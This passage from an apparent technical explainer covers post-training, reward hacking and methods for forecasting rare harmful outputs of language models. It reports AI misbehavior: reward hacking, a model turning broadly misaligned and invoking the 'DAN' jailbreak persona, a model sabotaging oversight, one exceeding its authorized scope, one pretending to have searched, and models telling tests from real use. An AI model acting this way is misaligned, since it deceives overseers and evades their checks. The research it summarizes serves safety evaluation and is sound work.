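Token masking guarantees a valid format but can force a model to produce poor content, and correcting this takes extra computation for every output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) moves some of that computation into training. For each input, it randomly samples three outputs and generates a fourth by beam search, all under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores them without the mask, and reward training with a KL penalty favors those with higher scores.

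The score has two parts and can be computed without correct answers. The first is the average log-probability of the output given the input. This tends to be higher for generic outputs that leave out information, so the second part is the average log-probability of the input given the output, which is higher when the output preserves the input's information. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Every method uses the mask. *Gloss* is a written notation for sign language.

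| Task | Original model, greedy | Original model, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating English into gloss | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Classifying research abstracts | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Finding names in text | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

GrammarRL beat greedy decoding on all three tasks with the same computation per output, although beam search was still better at finding names. Both parts of the score were necessary. With only the second, accuracy at finding names fell to 0.597, well below the original model's. A developer has to retrain the model for each new grammar. The mask is still what guarantees that the output follows the grammar, and training only makes the model more likely to write something sensible within it.

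### How far post-training reduces unwanted outputs

Training never reduces an output's probability to exactly zero, but the formula for Q* allows probabilities as low as one in a trillion with ordinary settings, which is effectively zero for most purposes. Developers can also add an independent safeguard, such as a filter. If a model breaks a rule once in a million responses and the filter misses 1 percent of violations, users see one violation per hundred million responses.

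Post-training changes behavior a great deal. On the school mathematics test, Olmo 3's single-attempt accuracy rose from 56 percent for the base model to 93 percent for the final Think model. Nadaf asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct Betley's eight questions before any harmful fine-tuning, and none of its 400 answers was misaligned. Fine-tuning on harmful data barely changed the two newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested.

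But a model that gives no violations in 400 answers could still have a true violation rate of up to 0.75 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the eight questions are not meant to provoke bad answers. On Domingues and colleagues' tests, which target specific behaviors, Qwen3.8-27B had a misalignment rate of 13.5 percent before any harmful fine-tuning. Deception rates at that stage ranged from 46 to 70 percent across the eight models. These rates are much higher than one in a million, so the model's inability to give an output a probability of exactly zero is not what limits current post-training.

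A model that breaks a rule once in a million requests would break it about a hundred times a day in a service that handles a hundred million requests a day. That may be acceptable if the result is a rude reply, but not if it is instructions for a nerve agent.

### Failures that rewards create

Some failures come from the reward, because a reward model is an imperfect substitute for what people want, and people disagree. In two early studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, paid raters agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons in one and 63 percent in the other. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes experiments in which a KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the starting model, but did not improve the quality that the score was supposed to measure.

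The formula for Q* shows how an error in the reward can make a rare output common. Suppose the starting model would write a particular meaningless text once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 15β above everything else. At the optimum, the text's odds are 3.3 million times higher, so it makes up 77 percent of responses. This is *reward hacking*, in which training increases the score by exploiting flaws in the scorer instead of doing the task.

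In an inherited failure, by contrast, a falsehood comes from likelihood training and the reward fails to correct it. If the scorer cannot tell a true statement from a false one and gives both the same reward, their relative probabilities under Q* are the same as in the starting model.

Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers in narrow fields such as car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or mentioned "DAN", a character that internet users invented to get around ChatGPT's rules. The reward caused the change, but the model had probably learned these characters in earlier training, because the reward was a single number per response, which carries far less information than a written example. In a separate experiment, a model that learned to exploit the scoring of real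 programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

For commercial models, the cause is often unknown. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Reward training could have caused this if it rewarded finishing tasks without penalizing actions outside that scope. The model could also have learned the behavior from text about people who get around obstacles, or its instructions could have been unclear about scope. Testing only the finished model would not show which cause was responsible. Researchers would need to run the same test on the base model and on versions saved after each stage of post-training, as Karouzos and colleagues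 did when studying output variety.

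## Predicting what a trained model will do

Developers can reliably forecast a model's average loss before they train it. They can forecast its score on a particular task less reliably, and they have the most difficulty predicting whether it will ever produce a particular output.

### From the loss to a task score

The loss averages over billions of next-token predictions, so faster progress on one kind of text tends to offset slower progress on another. The average therefore falls smoothly as models and corpora grow, and a scaling law fitted to small models usually predicts the loss of a larger one well.

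A task score depends on far fewer predictions than the loss does, and often on getting many of them right in a row. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gives each the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, the chance of writing the whole answer correctly is 0.1 percent. At 0.8 it is 11 percent, and at 0.95 it is 60 percent. Someone who tested only a model at 0.5 would see almost no sign of the ability.

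Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study's results on 46 tasks. They looked for tasks where the score followed a simple curve as the loss fell, because researchers can extend such a curve to larger models. They found only 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

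The curve also depends on how researchers set up the comparison. In one case, models trained on the RedPajama corpus answered questions about conversations better than models trained on the C4 corpus when both had the same loss on C4. When both had the same loss on program code, the C4 models did better. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details.

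The 39 percent comes from one set of tasks and from models that other teams had trained, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. For now, a developer has to check that a task's scores follow a regular trend before extrapolating. Post-training further complicates forecasts because it can change task scores a great deal, as it did for Olmo 3.

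### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can test a trained model directly instead of predicting its behavior from its loss. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers graded real responses in the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior.

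Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84 percent of the time. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made the others in hindsight.

The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehavior are much more common than others, and a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than that simple forecast, although it did better on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was for the model using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues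 attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools worked.

Real conversations have an advantage over purpose-built tests because a model is less likely to recognize them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell the two apart, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of those from real use. Since a prompt is evidence about what comes next, a model may respond differently to one that looks like a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses simulated deployment in its safety reviews.

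The method works only for behavior that is common enough to appear in the sample. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### A clean test and a billion queries

Suppose a model produces a dangerous output once in ten million queries. A billion queries then yield about 100 such outputs, but a test of 10,000 queries has a 99.9 percent chance of finding none.

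If a test of that size finds no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, because a model that failed at that rate would still have a 5 percent chance of passing. At that rate, a billion queries would produce 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the developer would need about 30 million queries without a failure.

These calculations assume that the test queries resemble real ones and that the queries are independent of each other. The reliability formula in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same restriction, so it does not cover long conversations or agents, where one task affects the next through memory or tools.

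An output that appears on average once in ten million queries might have that probability on every query, or it might appear every time on one query in ten million. In the second case, anyone who finds the right prompt can get the output at will. Real failures can be very unevenly spread. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors on school mathematics problems. The researchers sampled more heavily from such inputs, which let them measure error rates of 0.01 to 0.1 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent.

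### Importance sampling

Statisticians call this technique *importance sampling*. The program draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common than the real distribution p does, then corrects for the difference:

probability of the event = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, 0 if not]

For example, suppose the event occurs only when three tokens in the prompt take particular values, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The event then has a probability of 10⁻⁹. If the program instead draws each of the three values half of the time, the event occurs in one sample out of eight, and each occurrence has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. The estimate therefore averages 10⁻⁹, the true probability. A thousand samples give a standard error of about 8 percent of that value, and ordinary sampling would need over 140 billion samples to match it.

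The program has to find which inputs cause the event, and it may miss some. If a second combination of tokens also caused the event but q did not make it more common, a thousand samples would almost certainly not include it. The estimate would then be too low, and nothing would indicate the error.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words, with each token drawn independently. The methods had to estimate the probability that a particular target token would be the model's most probable next token. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of prompt to measure the true probabilities of this event, and chose target tokens for which they were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method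 could run the model only 65,536 times.

One of their importance-sampling methods uses gradients to find which tokens raise the target's logit, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The other starts with one prompt and changes one token at a time, accepting or rejecting each change by a Markov chain Monte Carlo rule, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

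### Estimates from activations

Importance sampling needs examples of the event, which may be impossible to find. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen number, but it is easy to estimate that number's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

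They therefore also tried to estimate probabilities from the model's activations without finding a prompt that causes the event. Their main method of this kind records the activations just before the last layer on ordinary prompts. It splits each activation vector into two parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would make the target token the most probable.

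Suppose the event occurs only when both parts have unusual values, and each part has one in 1 of every 10,000 prompts. Among 65,536 prompts, about 6.6 have each unusual value, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations produce the event, a probability of about 10⁻⁸. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent. But if the second part is unusual in 1 percent of the prompts where the first one is, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher.

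Both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not have in practice.

### How to grade an estimate

The adjustment was necessary because of the loss Wu and Hilton used to grade the estimates. The loss is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

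Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this with a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The new losses are still strictly proper, so the best possible estimate is the true probability. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The method that recombines activations overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

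Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with activations typical of ordinary prompts and scores each by how close the target token comes to being the most probable. Each round keeps the activations whose scores pass a new, higher threshold, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below that threshold. The rounds continue until the target token is the most probable. If a tenth of the activations pass each of eight thresholds, the estimated probability of the rare event is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸.

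When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before choosing a method.

The true probabilities in these comparisons are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of 48 percent. The activation methods can also count activations that no actual text would produce. All these results concern one token in a model with at most four layers, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could simply block it.

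Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the splitting idea to full-size models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access only to the models' responses. They estimated the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 queries. Their prompts were artificial sequences of tokens built from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they built the prompts with a different model. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often such long responses occur in real use.

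### Rare responses to a single request

The methods of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu treat the prompt as random and the model's choice of token as fixed for each prompt. Chat systems usually sample their responses, so the same request can get many refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without using tricks to get around the refusals.

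| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which responses were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the figures in the last column. If the judging model wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63 percent of the requests even for a model that never wrote anything harmful. The large differences between models suggest that such mistakes do not explain all of the results.

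To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a direction associated with harmful responses. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. These weights become erratic if the two models differ too much, so the researchers also mixed the two or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, which ordinary sampling would most likely miss. It requires access to the model's parameters.

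### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A developer can't estimate this probability for every query that users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small sample of queries. They call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its *elicitation probability*, p, and calculate the score −ln(−ln p) for each test query. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how many queries it takes, on average, to find one that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries.

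A straight line here means that −log p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 1 in 10,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
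| 100 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using requests for dangerous information that another model had written. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against those sets. For the chance of at least one harmful response, they simulated up to 500,000 queries. The next table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

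| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Of the forecasts of the highest probability, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, but some missed by far more. The line's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve's.

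To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer or of a keyword in it. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for useful information. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test queries. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. A deployment with a billion queries is a million times larger than a test with 1,000, which is outside the range they checked.

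### When users or prompts change

The method of Jones and colleagues also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Suppose one query in 10 million uses a prompt that always causes a failure. If somebody posts that prompt online and its share rises to one in 10,000, it will cause 100,000 failures per billion queries instead of 100, even though the model has not changed.

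Importance sampling over prompts has the same weakness, because it estimates the probability under one distribution p. Wu and Hilton could calculate p for every prompt because they drew each token independently, but nobody has a formula for the probability that users will type a given prompt. The activation methods also depend on the activations that the test prompts produce.

An estimate for one fixed request stays valid no matter who sends it, but it may not apply if the request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get around the refusals. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the probability of a harmful response from about 1 in a million to 19 percent.

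They also used the estimates for some of these rewordings to predict the worst case among the others, and the predictions were good. But they split the rewordings at random, so the "unseen" ones were mostly new versions of requests already in the test set. The result does not show how well the method would predict responses to a new kind of request.

Changes in prompts may have a modest effect in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues calculate that, for GPT-5.4, the difference between the old and new conversations alone would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. When they replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These results concern fairly common behavior and users who mostly weren't trying to cause it, whereas someone looking for a failure will keep changing the prompt until the failure occurs.

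### Different answers at temperature zero

With greedy decoding (temperature zero), the same prompt should always give the same text. Wu and Hilton's method and Eshra and colleagues' method both rely on this. On a shared server, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still make the text vary.

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds up billions of numbers for each token.

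To save time, servers process prompts from several users together in a *batch*. The number of prompts in a batch can change how the hardware groups its additions, and therefore how it rounds the results, so a prompt's logits may depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the text then continues from a different token. If this happened once in 1,000 tokens, 63 percent of 1,000-token answers would differ from the answer without rounding differences.

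Engineers can ensure that the same prompt always gives the same text by having the hardware add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually makes the model slower. Developers can then reproduce a failure that a user has reported and look for its cause, but they still can't predict responses to new prompts. The hash function SHA-256 is also repeatable, and the only known way to find its output for a new input is to compute it. Developers likewise have to run the model on a prompt to find out what it will write, and there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.
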